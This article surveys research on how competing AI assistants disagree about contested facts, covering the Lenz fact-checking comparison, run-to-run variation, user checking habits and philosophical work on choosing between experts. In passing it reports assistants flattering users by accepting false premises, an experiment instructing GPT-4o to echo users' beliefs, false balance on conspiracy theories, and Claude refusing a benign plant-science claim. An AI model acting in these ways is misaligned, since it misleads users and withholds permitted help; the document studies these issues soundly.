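# What users learn when competing AI assistants disagree on contested facts

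## What it means for AI assistants to disagree about a fact

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity, that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that learned from huge amounts of text, usually with a web search tool. People increasingly use assistants to check whether a disputed claim is true, and competing assistants often give different answers to the same question. Researchers have begun to measure how often they disagree and what people do when they notice.

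Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, had five models that could search the web rate each of 1,000 claims from users of a fact-checking platform as True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False. One claim, dated 20 May 2026, was that the US Senate had approved a resolution to halt hostilities by American armed forces against Iran. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated it True, GPT-5.6-Sol and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research rated it Mostly False, and Grok 4.5 rated it False.

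The Senate voted 50 to 47 on 19 May, but only to advance the measure, as Majumdar (2026) reported at the time in *US Senate advances measure to limit Trump's Iran war powers*. It approved the measure on 23 June, the first time it had passed one of this kind during the war, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump’s Iran war provoked the Senate* (2026). The researchers told the models to judge the claim as of 20 May, when it was false or at best a generous description of a procedural step. But their dataset dates from July, when a web search would have turned up many reports of the June vote. The platform's own page on the claim, Lenz's *The United States Senate has approved a resolution* (2026), now rates it Mostly True. The qualification concerns the word "halting", because the resolution directed the president to withdraw forces but could not by itself stop them.

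Someone who asked Claude would have thought the Senate had acted, while someone who asked Grok would have thought it had not. Someone who saw all five verdicts would also know that at least one model had made a mistake or answered a different question, because True and False cannot both be right on any single reading of the claim. The split doesn't show which. The majority verdict, by three to two, was False, which is right for 20 May but misleading for anyone asking in July. The dates of the two votes would settle the matter, but a bare verdict leaves them out.

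### Four kinds of contested fact

A contested fact is a publicly disputed claim that is either true or false, unlike a matter of taste or values. What anyone can learn from a disagreement between assistants depends a good deal on why people dispute the claim.

Sometimes public argument continues long after the evidence has settled the matter, as with conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001. When assistants disagree on a claim like this, at least one of them is misinforming its user. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) put such theories to several older chatbots and found that all but one tended to label them explicitly as conspiracy theories. The exception, Grok-2 Mini in its "Fun Mode", mostly stayed non-committal and gave both sides. This is false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one.

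Other claims are unsettled even among experts. Nobody yet knows whether the Iran resolution binds the president, because both chambers passed it in a form that does not need his signature. Courts will probably have to decide whether the vote was more than symbolic, according to a Reuters report in Prothom Alo, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*. An assistant that answers with a flat yes or no goes beyond what lawyers know, and five assistants that disagree may reflect the uncertainty better than five that agree.

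Assistants can disagree about breaking news when the answer exists but has not reached every system, and this kind of disagreement can disappear within days. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus recounts how Wired asked several assistants about the US capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, hours after it happened. ChatGPT replied that the capture had not happened, and Perplexity also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's assistant got it right.

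Models can also agree on every underlying fact and still disagree about a claim whose truth depends on its wording. Jordanov and colleagues' list of the widest disagreements includes the statement that slavery is illegal in every country. Gemini rated it True, Claude and Grok Mostly True, and GPT and Sonar False. The answer depends on whether "illegal" means that no country's law recognises the ownership of people, or that every country's criminal law punishes it.

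Real claims can fall into more than one of these categories. The Iran claim was breaking news in May, it depends on what "approved" and "halting" mean, and it relates to a legal question that is still open.

### Disagreement between models and wavering within one

Model disagreement means that different models give incompatible answers to the same question at the same time. Any such disagreement might be due to run-to-run variation, where one model gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. This happens because models normally pick each next word partly at random. Reducing the randomness does not fully eliminate the variation. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, cites evidence that outputs vary even under settings meant to prevent this.

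ChatGPT sometimes changes its answer when asked the same question again. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) gave it 719 hypotheses from published business research and asked ten times, in identical words, whether each was true. In the 2025 round, with GPT-5 mini, the model was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses, wrong all ten times on 13.9%, and changed its answer on about 13%. The researchers stress that more than a quarter of the hypotheses got at least one wrong answer, but that figure combines inconsistent answers with consistently wrong ones.

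A newer model did somewhat better on a different task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 reports by AI agents on their own unfinished work, eight times each, and reached the same verdict all eight times on 91.1%. A single verdict differed from the model's usual one about 2.3% of the time. If five models each departed from their usual verdicts at that rate, independently of one another, at least one would do so on 1 − 0.977⁵, or about 11%, of claims. Jordanov and colleagues found that the five verdicts were not unanimous on 63%. Contested claims and a five-point scale surely make a model's verdicts vary more than they did in that audit, but they would have to vary far more to explain the difference.

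It is harder to tell whether models disagree about a single claim. Jordanov and colleagues ran each claim once per model and expect that a rerun would shift their numbers, so we can't know whether "False" was Grok's usual answer to the Iran claim. The remedy is to ask each model repeatedly and compare the majority answers, as *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) does for AI judges that decide which of two other models performs better. In one such comparison, Gemini backed the expected winner in all ten runs, while two versions of Claude Sonnet each did so in four. Gemini and Sonnet therefore disagree by majority, but because Sonnet's answer varies, a user who asked each of them once would see them agree four times in ten.

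### Why models diverge

Companies train their models on different data and with different methods, so the models have different strengths and biases. Training also stops at a cut-off date, and a model has to look up anything that happened later. This seems to explain the Maduro error, since the version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a September 2024 cut-off. But when the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, put the same question to ChatGPT two days after the raid, it got the correct answer because ChatGPT searched the web. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) concludes that the weak point was the automatic decision whether to search. Companies do not disclose how that decision works. An earlier round of the Lenz test shows the effect of search on a single model. Digital Today reported that Gemini 3 Pro without search rejected the claim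 that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had received a nomination for the 2026 Nobel Peace Prize, while the same model with search correctly accepted it.

Assistants' answers also depend on what their searches find. Over five months, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about viral claims just before and again after publishing its own verdicts. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real corrected its answer once the fact-check was online. For an AI-generated image of the Earth supposedly taken from the Artemis II spacecraft, Grok and one Gemini model changed their answers, while two other Gemini models kept calling it real. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. The objection is fair, and it also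 means that two people who say they "asked Gemini" may have used different systems.

Some disagreements are more about labels than facts. In the Lenz test, Gemini rated 83% of the claims plain True or False, while Sonar did so for only 43%, although both had the same one-line definition of each label. A model that readily uses "mostly" can disagree with one that prefers plain True or False, even when they weigh the evidence identically. In an earlier round, the researchers had offered the label Misleading, an arguably vague term that they replaced with Mixed and Mostly False.

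How companies tune their assistants also contributes to disagreement. Grok's Fun Mode was a choice about tone, but it also changed how the assistant handled questions of fact. Even two products from one company can differ. The British consumer organisation Which? tested both Gemini and the AI summaries above Google's search results, and Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes the differences in accuracy and quality as at times striking.

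Assistants can also differ when one answers and another refuses. Claude Fable 5 returned no valid output on 145 of the 1,000 Lenz claims, for reasons that could include safety filters and timeouts, and the researchers used an older Claude model to fill in nearly all the missing results. Both Claude models refused a claim about the effect of two plant compounds on a citrus bacterium. The online edition of *Beyond Benchmarks* attributes this to noise in the safety filter.

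Finally, the user's phrasing can change the answer. Which? asked six AI tools how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance", when the real yearly limit on these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the wrong figure, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. Similarly, Cicek and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to call whatever hypothesis it was given true, so in 2025 it gave the right answer only 16.4% of the time on hypotheses that the original research had failed to support. Jordanov and colleagues removed this influence by rewriting every claim in neutral language, so people typing their own questions may well see more disagreement than the Lenz figures suggest.

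### Where people meet disagreement, and whether they check

The simplest way to encounter a disagreement is to ask two apps the same question. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that about half use chatbots, four in ten use them to search for information and 13% use them for news. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of adults use ChatGPT and 24% use Gemini. The Next Web (2026) reports from the same survey that 49% use any chatbot, so at least 19% of adults, or roughly two in five chatbot users, must use both ChatGPT and Gemini. Six in ten adults also read the AI summaries in search results, so a person can come across a second opinion without looking for one.

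Other products, such as TeamAI, send one prompt to several models and show the replies side by side, so users can see where they disagree. On the social network X, users tag Grok or Perplexity under a post to ask whether it is true, and the answer is public. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of more than 1.5 million such requests in English between February and September 2025.

People can use two assistants without comparing them, and the evidence on checking is patchier. In the Which? survey of 4,189 UK adults in September 2025, more than half used AI to search the web, and around half of those users trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% worldwide, up from 7% a year earlier. A third of these users have asked a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source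 is. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, 42% of them say they always or often click through to the original reporting.

The most direct figures come from F-Secure, a security company with an interest in the subject. Its *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 people in the US and UK, found that 35.5% of users rarely or never check an answer that sounds confident, while 29.9% regularly do. It also found that 35.3% had used AI to fact-check AI, but that figure combines people who consulted a rival assistant with people who went back to the one they had just used. Among those who check, one in five ask the same chatbot again, which tests little beyond whether its answers vary from run to run. None of these figures measures how many people put the same question to two competing assistants.

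### Measuring what people do with advice

To study how advice changes minds, researchers mostly use an experiment called the Judge-Advisor System, in which a person answers a question, sees advice, and answers again. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used it with panels of one, three or five AI advisers. Participants read a short profile of a stranger, predicted something about that person, such as whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, and rated their confidence from one to seven. They then saw each adviser's prediction in turn, with a short explanation. To show they had read each explanation, they had to pick out the features it relied on. Then they predicted again. Researchers need the first answer to tell a person who followed the advice from one who already agreed with it.

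Comparing the two answers gives three measures. Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Suppose a woman answers ten true-or-false questions and then sees an assistant's answers, seven of them right and three wrong:

| | First answer matched the advice | Conflicted, and she switched | Conflicted, and she kept her answer |
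|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right (7 questions) | 4 | 1 (appropriate) | 2 (under-reliance) |
| Advice wrong (3 questions) | 1 | 1 (over-reliance) | 1 (appropriate) |

The advice corrected one of her mistakes and introduced another, so her score stayed at six and doesn't reflect either change. She would have scored seven by copying the assistant throughout. With perfectly appropriate reliance, she would have scored nine, missing only the last question, which she and the assistant both had wrong from the start.

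The rate of over-reliance depends on which questions the researcher counts. The user disagreed with wrong advice on two questions and gave in on one of them, a rate of one in two. She received wrong advice on three questions in all, and her final answer matched it on two, a rate of two in three. A researcher could call either rate over-reliance.

A panel adds a further complication because, when the advisers disagree, any answer agrees with one and contradicts another. Researchers therefore need a reference point, usually the panel's majority, which Tsuchiya and Baba recorded alongside the individual predictions. The measures also require a known correct answer. Census records provide one for incomes, and the evidence provides one for a long-debunked conspiracy theory. A legal question still before the courts has no settled answer yet, and for a claim like the one about slavery, the researcher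 would first have to decide what the words mean.

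## Three views on whether users should see the disagreement

Users who trust an assistant too much can be misled, while those who trust it too little may miss useful help. The people who build and study assistants disagree about whether seeing a rival's answer would correct either mistake, and they take three broad positions. Some want users to see where models disagree, because disagreement is a sign that something has gone wrong. Others would give one well-sourced answer that states its own uncertainty, because most users can't tell which of two confident systems is right. A third group cares most about whether the models are independent, arguing that models with the same training texts and search results will make the same mistakes, so counting their answers proves little.

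Several of these people were writing about software, health advice or company decisions, and few had contested facts in mind. Some of their arguments apply better than others to a disputed claim about a Senate vote.

### Show people the disagreement

Ian O'Byrne, who writes about digital literacy, argues that "no single source or AI holds all the answers", so anyone with an important question should ask several. Duke University's *Using an AI council to improve reasoning verification and decision making* (2026) makes a more careful case for an AI council, a prompt or workflow that puts one question to several AI "perspectives", such as a skeptic and a citation checker, and then combines their replies. It says a council makes users less likely to settle on the first answer and more likely to notice an assumption or a doubt, but doesn't promise that it will "force" the truth out of a model.

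Companies have begun to sell versions of this. CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* describes a mode that runs a query through three models at once. Another model then reviews the replies, resolves conflicts where it can and writes a single answer that marks where the models agreed and diverged. Microsoft offers a Model Council in Copilot's Researcher tool, which can write several reports on the same query. For programmers, Mozilla.ai's *The Star Chamber* collects code reviews from several companies' models because "every AI model has blind spots". Programmers who get conflicting reviews can run the code to check them, but people who get conflicting verdicts on a news story usually have no such test.

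A second argument concerns authority. *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021) described search engines changing from lists of sources into something like an oracle, and warned that the drawbacks were greater than they might first appear. Unlike a direct answer, a list makes it obvious that there are several sources. *CARE* (2026), a study of how people look up reproductive health information, found that every participant checked at least two sources when using Google, but some did not when using ChatGPT. One participant knew the system deserved only limited trust, but said that "because it's given to me so confidently, I do trust it".

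That confidence is partly a matter of style. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that the ratio of certain to tentative language in AI answers was 0.39 for a GPT model without search and 0.49 for two systems that used search. The systems drew more on assertive passages and wrote summaries that sounded more certain than their sources warranted. Users also had no way of knowing that the same query gave different answers elsewhere, which a contradicting answer would at least show them.

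The most extensive data behind this view come from *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025). Its latest version compares 27 AI systems with Google searches from January 2026. To measure how wide a range of claims each system makes about a topic, the researchers gave every system 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, free speech and the Berlin Wall. A language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

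They then scored each system with a formula ecologists use to measure species diversity, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of claims with meaning i. If a system makes ten different claims equally often, it scores 10. If one claim accounts for 91% of its output and nine others for 1% each, it scores only about 1.6, because a user would nearly always get the same claim.

Every system scored lower on diversity than the top 40 Google results. The best, GPT-5, averaged 2,621 against 3,110 for search, which was 18.7% more diverse. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reverses the comparison and describes chatbots as 18.7% less diverse, but the same scores put GPT-5 about 16% below search. The true gap is probably larger, because the method for making the samples comparable tended to understate the diversity of the search results. Giving models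 web pages to draw on raised the average score from about 940 to about 1,600. Newer models were generally more diverse than older ones, but larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more.

This only partly supports the worry about relying on a single source. False claims add to the score just as true ones do, and Wright and colleagues caution that diversity needs to be weighed alongside factual accuracy. Hardly anyone reads 40 web pages on a topic or asks a chatbot about it 200 times, so the comparison is between what a whole population would come across by searching and by asking one assistant. The researchers also scored each system separately, so the results don't show how much a second assistant would add to the first.

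A Reuters Institute paper on journalists and experts (2026) states that "Democracy requires adversarial exchanges, not quiet consensus". The case for a single answer starts from the idea in the title of the paper's next chapter, "You're gonna have to trust somebody".

### Give one good answer

Most assistants already work this way, and few people have felt a need to defend it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed account of what doing it well would take. They argue that people depend on the testimony of others because nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, and that people will increasingly depend on AI. To deserve that trust, they say, an AI should be demonstrably competent and its claims should be open to refutation, and technical systems should record where its information came from. They all work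 at Google, which makes Gemini. They don't argue that users should be kept from seeing rival answers, but if an assistant met their standard, users would have much less reason to consult a second one.

The Iran claim shows why a single answer is appealing. A good one would give the date and effect of each of the two Senate votes in one sentence, which would be more useful to readers than five verdicts ranging from True to False.

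A single answer also takes less effort to use. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) points out that patients may lack the health literacy or the time to combine information from several websites, many full of technical language. An assistant can do that work for them. According to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026), it can draw on far more sources than a person would normally consult, and it may be the only affordable advice for someone without access to health care. But the same paper warns that users may mistake polished language for reliability and skip checking when it matters most. The case for a single answer depends on the assistant conveying its uncertainty accurately, which the figures in *Answer Bubbles* suggest current systems often fail to do.

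### How a novice might choose between two experts

The philosophical argument against simply showing people a disagreement predates chatbots. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson could reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, which he called the novice/2-expert problem. The novice either has no opinion on the subject or doesn't trust their own enough to use it, and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before having to decide.

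Some philosophers hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. As Goldman notes, this doesn't help here. The novice may have some reason to believe each expert, but can't believe both, because they contradict each other. Any reason to prefer one has to come from something the novice can find out about them. He lists five possible sources of evidence:

1. the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's;
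2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals by people able to judge expertise, including formal credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

A chatbot user can get plenty of arguments by asking each assistant for its reasons, or by pasting one assistant's reply into the other and requesting a rebuttal. Goldman separates statements that a novice can check, such as the date of a Senate vote, from those that only an expert can, such as the legal force of a resolution. Where novices can't follow the evidence, he thinks they can still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more. Quick, smooth replies may also be a sign, though a weak one, since a well-coached witness can give them too. This second sign is worthless for chatbots, because they all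 reply quickly and smoothly whether they are right or wrong.

Agreement is just as easy to collect, since asking a third and fourth assistant takes minutes. Its value depends on whether their answers are independent.

Assistants have no degrees, but a benchmark score works as a rough credential, and the Lenz comparison and Full Fact's tests are the right kind of outside appraisal. Users have to look for these results, however, and a high score in mathematics is little evidence that an assistant answers questions about the Senate accurately. A product like Perplexity's council has one model review the others' replies, but that reviewer is also a language model and may have the same blind spots.

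Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A user who asks Grok about Elon Musk, or Gemini about a lawsuit against Google, can see a similar conflict of interest. On most contested facts, the companies either have no such conflict or all share the same one. Goldman thought a bias shared by a whole field was especially hard for a novice to detect.

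He expected track records to be the best evidence. A novice who can't judge today's answer can still judge some earlier ones, because a statement that is hard to check at one time can be easy to check later. Few people can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must have knowledge that the novice lacks.

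When ChatGPT denied the breaking news that the US had captured Maduro, its users could find out within hours that it was wrong. Users can also quiz an assistant about their own job or home town, where they already know the answers, whereas the juror in Goldman's example can't research the witnesses' records. But an assistant that is right about plumbing may still be wrong about vaccines, and companies replace their models so often that a track record soon goes out of date. For an old conspiracy theory, the truth may never become plain to everyone.

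Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed, a cause for neither elation nor gloom". It gives advocates of a single answer a good argument, since many users who see two answers will have no sound way to choose between them. But a person with only one expert is no better at judging that expert, and sees no disagreement that might prompt them to try. His list counts most clearly against showing only verdicts, because five labels without reasons, sources or past results leave the user with little to go on except how many assistants are on each side.

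### An experiment with political knowledge

If consulting only one assistant harmed people's knowledge, the harm should appear when they use one instead of a search engine. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They had reason to think the question mattered, because 32% of chatbot users in their survey of 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election had used one to look into political issues. That is as many as 13% of eligible voters.

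In the main experiment, 1,147 UK residents rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy on a seven-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either internet search or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model). Participants researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and then rated all the statements again. The other two topics showed how much ratings would have changed without research.

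Researching a topic helped people tell true statements from false ones, and it made almost no difference whether they used a chatbot or search. In the researchers' statistical model, the gain from research was 0.26 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32), and the additional effect of using a chatbot was 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). The interval for the chatbot effect includes, and extends beyond, the whole range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible, so a small difference in either direction remains possible. The result also held for each chatbot separately. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search users.

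In a further experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers tried to make the chatbot worse by telling GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a side chosen at random. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned. This is reassuring but rather surprising, since one might expect a chatbot that flatters its users to leave their false beliefs in place.

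These results weaken the argument from diversity, because search offers a wider range of claims, yet the people who used it didn't end up better informed. But the experiment compared one assistant with search, not with several assistants, so no participant had to deal with two chatbots that contradicted each other. The three chatbots produced similar results, perhaps because they mostly gave the same answers on these well-covered topics. If so, a second opinion would have added little. The study also used models from 2024, mostly without web search, and left out any with a reputation for strong political bias. It shows that one assistant can be good enough for familiar political questions, but it is much weaker evidence about claims on which assistants disagree.

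### Independence first

In *Why consensus is not verification*, a Thomson Reuters Institute article advising executives who use AI, Engelland (2026) gives the main objection to counting models: "Consensus among AI systems is not the same as correctness". Engelland warns that models from different companies can make the same errors, so their agreement may reflect a shared blind spot. Engelland still wants several models, but wants designers to build real disagreement into the system and keep it visible.

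Some tools encourage the opposite habit. *LLMartini* (2025), an interface that combines several models' answers into one text, keeps both versions where the models differ and lets the user switch between them. Where they match, it merges the passages and removes the highlighting to "indicate high consensus and reliability". This is reasonable if the models reached the same answer independently. If they all copied it from one bad source, the reader sees no sign that the passage needs checking.

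Goldman had made the same point about human experts. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, then once you know the guru's opinion, a thousand followers who agree add nothing, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it from one if they all got it from the same place. A second opinion adds weight only if the second person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

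He describes two ways that can happen. The second expert might have separate evidence, such as another eyewitness or another experiment, or might examine the first expert's reasoning critically and be prepared to reject it. For assistants, that could mean one model reads the Senate's own record while another reads news reports, or one model checks whether the other's sources support its answer. By contrast, every model that had accepted the fake Ryanair picture changed its answer after Full Fact published a correction. The correction was right, but the models' new agreement probably added little evidence beyond the correction itself.

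In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the majority is often a bad idea, but argues that opinions can sometimes add weight even when they aren't independent. He says Goldman's formal argument to the contrary relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even if he is right, a user who relies on a count of assistants' answers still needs some idea of where those answers came from, and assistants give only partial clues.

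If two models learned from the same texts and read the same web pages, their agreement may be weak evidence that they are right. If they still contradict each other, at least one has made a mistake or read the question differently. So the need for independent models is a much stronger objection to using a panel as a vote than to using its disagreements as a warning. A lack of disagreement doesn't rule out a mistake, because models that share an error won't contradict each other about it. A council like Duke's is open to a related objection: if one model plays both the skeptic and the citation checker, neither role gives it knowledge that it lacked.

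This position is also about protecting minority answers. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) examine disagreement within the development of a single system. Developers often pay people to label examples, such as posts that may or may not be hateful, and keep the majority's label when the labellers disagree. This can discard the judgment of the people who know most about the matter. Fazelpour and Fleisher link such practices to systems that wrongly mark posts in African American English as toxic, or fail to recognise homophobic posts as hate speech. They call the general problem perspectival homogenization, meaning that some step in development excludes or weakens relevant disagreement without good reason.

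They also argue that disagreement matters on complex factual questions, as well as on questions of taste or politics. A dissenter may have evidence that the others lack, or may make them spell out an assumption. But they think disagreement has to be relevant to the task to be valuable, and that someone who is merely misinformed may contribute nothing.

Fazelpour and Fleisher separate this from the problem of many similar models. Suppose several companies build content filters, and each follows the majority of its own labellers. Every filter will have blind spots, but if the companies hired labellers from very different places, the blind spots will differ too. If they all hired similar people, the filters may well fail in the same cases. So whether five assistants from five companies share blind spots depends on how similar the companies' choices were, not just on whether each company suppressed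 dissent.

The case for keeping minority answers applies fairly well to panels. On the Iran claim, a display that reported only the majority would have hidden the two verdicts of True. But because the right answer depended on the date, showing those verdicts is useful only if the user also sees the reasons behind them. Advice to check that sources are independent is far easier for companies and researchers to follow than for users, who can't inspect training data or search systems.

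### Where the views part

These positions differ largely over facts that experiments could settle. The first is whether an assistant is more likely to be wrong when a rival contradicts it. Suppose an assistant gets one question in ten wrong, and rivals contradict it on half of all questions. If its error rate is 18% on the disputed half and 2% on the rest, a contradiction is a good reason to check the answer. If the rates are 11% and 9%, the contradiction is hardly worth mentioning, and a single answer with its uncertainty stated would do as well. Another is how often all the models agree on a wrong answer, which matters most to people who put independence first. If such errors were rare even among similar models, these people would have to take agreement more seriously. If the errors were common, products that present agreement as reassurance would be misleading their users.

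Even a good warning is useless if people misread it. Experimenters can test how people respond by showing some of them one assistant's answer and others the same answer beside a contradicting one, then comparing which group ends up closer to the truth. The results would support showing disagreement if people gave up wrong answers much more often than right ones, but not if they gave up both equally, went back to whatever their party believes, or decided that nobody knows, much as false balance in the news might lead them to do. To test the concern about independence, researchers could tell some participants that three agreeing assistants had all relied on one article. An honest label might be enough if those participants then gave the agreement less weight. Otherwise, it would be safer not to show how many assistants agree.

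Users might also learn which assistants to trust as they see more disagreements. This would be the track-record evidence that Goldman hoped for, and it is probably the best answer to his problem that advocates of showing disagreement could offer. They would need to show that people move towards the more accurate assistant, including on subjects where the truth takes a long time to come out. If people instead moved towards the assistant that agreed with them or wrote most fluently, it would be better to have outsiders test the assistants and give users one answer from a system that passed. Even if users learned to pick the most accurate assistant, people who care about independence would worry that everyone would settle on it and inherit its remaining mistakes. Evidence that people keep a second source after finding a good one would ease that worry.

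It is harder to find out whether competition improves the public's beliefs overall. Formal models can show when it should, but their results depend on what users reward. Evidence that accurate assistants gain users, and that false beliefs then become less common, would favour open rivalry. If companies won users by flattering them, the case for standards like those Marchal and colleagues propose would be stronger, however many assistants there were. Those who put independence first expect variety to help only if the models really differ. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) claims in its title that such variety does help. Knowledge collapse is a narrowing of the ideas people come across as AI replaces other sources. If a market with many brands but similar models corrected errors as quickly as one with different models, the case for protecting diversity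 would be much weaker.

Presenting disagreement differently might bring the positions closer together. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend that people who disagree exchange their justifications as well as their conclusions, and the same could apply to a panel. Quanta Magazine reports early experiments in which a debate between two models helped a judge recognise the truth, which suggests that people can learn more from an argument than from a pair of verdicts. A fair comparison would give everyone the same sources and the same amount of time, a few minutes. One group would read a good single answer about the Senate vote, and another would read two conflicting answers with the reason for each. If the second group did better, the objection to showing disagreement would apply only to bad displays. If it did no better with any layout, the second answer would only add reading. Advocates of independence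 would want the test to include claims that both models got wrong, since users would see no disagreement on those claims under any layout.

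## How often assistants disagree, and about what

The fullest figures on disagreement come from the test that included the Iran claim. Jordanov and colleagues obtained usable verdicts from all five models on 997 claims. For each claim, they measured the gap between the two most distant verdicts on the scale from True to False.

| Widest gap | Example | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All five chose True | 365 | 37% |
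| One step | True and Mostly True | 400 | 40% |
| Two steps | True and Mixed | 123 | 12% |
| Three steps | True and Mostly False | 75 | 8% |
| Four steps | True and False | 34 | 3% |

The study's headline figure, disagreement on 63% of claims, covers every row except the first. It includes claims where only one model in five picked a neighbouring label. Labels differed by two steps or more on 23% of claims, and these are more likely to be real disputes.

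Someone who compares two assistants will see less disagreement than someone who compares five. Across the ten pairs of models, the two models chose different labels on about 37% of claims on average. Gemini and Grok differed least often, on 24% of claims, and Gemini and Sonar most often, on 51%.

Much of the difference between Gemini and Sonar comes from how they use the labels. Gemini rated 60% of claims True and 7% Mostly True, while Sonar rated 32% True and 28% Mostly True. With their overall label shares, the two models could have matched on at most about 59% of claims, which is the sum of the smaller share for each label. Even if they had ranked the claims from most to least true in the same order, they would have labeled at least four in ten differently.

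Gemini and Grok match so often partly because both tend to answer plain True or False. For the same reason, they are usually the two at opposite ends when a claim splits the panel completely. On sixteen of the twenty claims with the widest gaps, one answered True and the other False.

### Measuring agreement across the whole panel

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among all five models relative to chance. The formula is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement the models actually showed and Dₑ is the average disagreement if all 4,985 verdicts were shuffled and dealt out again, five to each claim. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The version for ordered labels gives wide gaps more weight, so in this data a split between True and False counts about four times as much as one between True and Mostly True.

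The five models scored 0.77, which means they disagreed about 23% as much as shuffled verdicts would. (The share of claims with wide gaps is also 23%, by coincidence.) Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data that scored at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from scores between 0.667 and 0.80. By that standard the models are not interchangeable, and people may not be either. Jordanov and colleagues cite a score of 0.619 among the people who labelled AVeriTeC, a well-known collection of real claims. That score shows that human fact-checkers disagree too, but it uses a different measure of agreement and can't be compared directly with the models' score.

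The models agreed most often on clear-cut claims. When at least three of the five models chose True, all five did 54% of the time, compared with 5% for Mostly True.

The models disagreed most on health claims, differing on 75% of the 181 claims and by two steps or more on 30%. The figures for the 164 history claims were 54% and 13%. Politics was close to the average, at 66% and 25%. Many of the claims that users submitted are obscure rather than controversial, so the Lenz figures are only a rough guide to how often assistants disagree about publicly contested facts. One of the widest splits, for example, was over whether the makers of *The Boondocks*, an animated series, had the PAL video standard in mind for its first season.

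### Stated confidence

Users could in principle tell from an assistant's confidence when other assistants would answer differently. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and 76% of ratings were 9 or 10. Gemini gave a 9 or 10 on 96% of claims and Claude on about half, so the same rating means different things from different models. The alpha for confidence was only 0.44.

The lowest of the five ratings was much more informative. On 451 claims, every model gave at least a 9, and only 3% of those claims had a gap of two steps or more. On 149 claims, at least one model gave a 6 or lower, and 54% of those had a gap that large. Claude gave a rating that low on 121 of the 149, so this signal came mostly from one model. A company that runs a panel of models could use the lowest rating to flag likely disagreements, but someone chatting with one assistant normally sees no rating.

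The researchers had no answer key, so these figures don't show which models were wrong when they disagreed, or how often all five were wrong together. Kosta Jordanov also runs Lenz, the fact-checking platform that supplied the claims, and has an interest in showing that chatbots contradict each other. But the researchers published every verdict and their code, so anyone can check the counts.

### Do the labels create the disagreement?

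An earlier round, from May 2026, shows how much the test's design matters. Jordanov, then the sole author, used four labels (True, Mostly True, Misleading and False) and found disagreement on 67% of 1,000 claims, close to the later 63%. But the most serious disagreements, in which at least one model answered True and another False, fell from 21% of claims in May to 3% in August. Alpha rose from 0.64 to 0.77.

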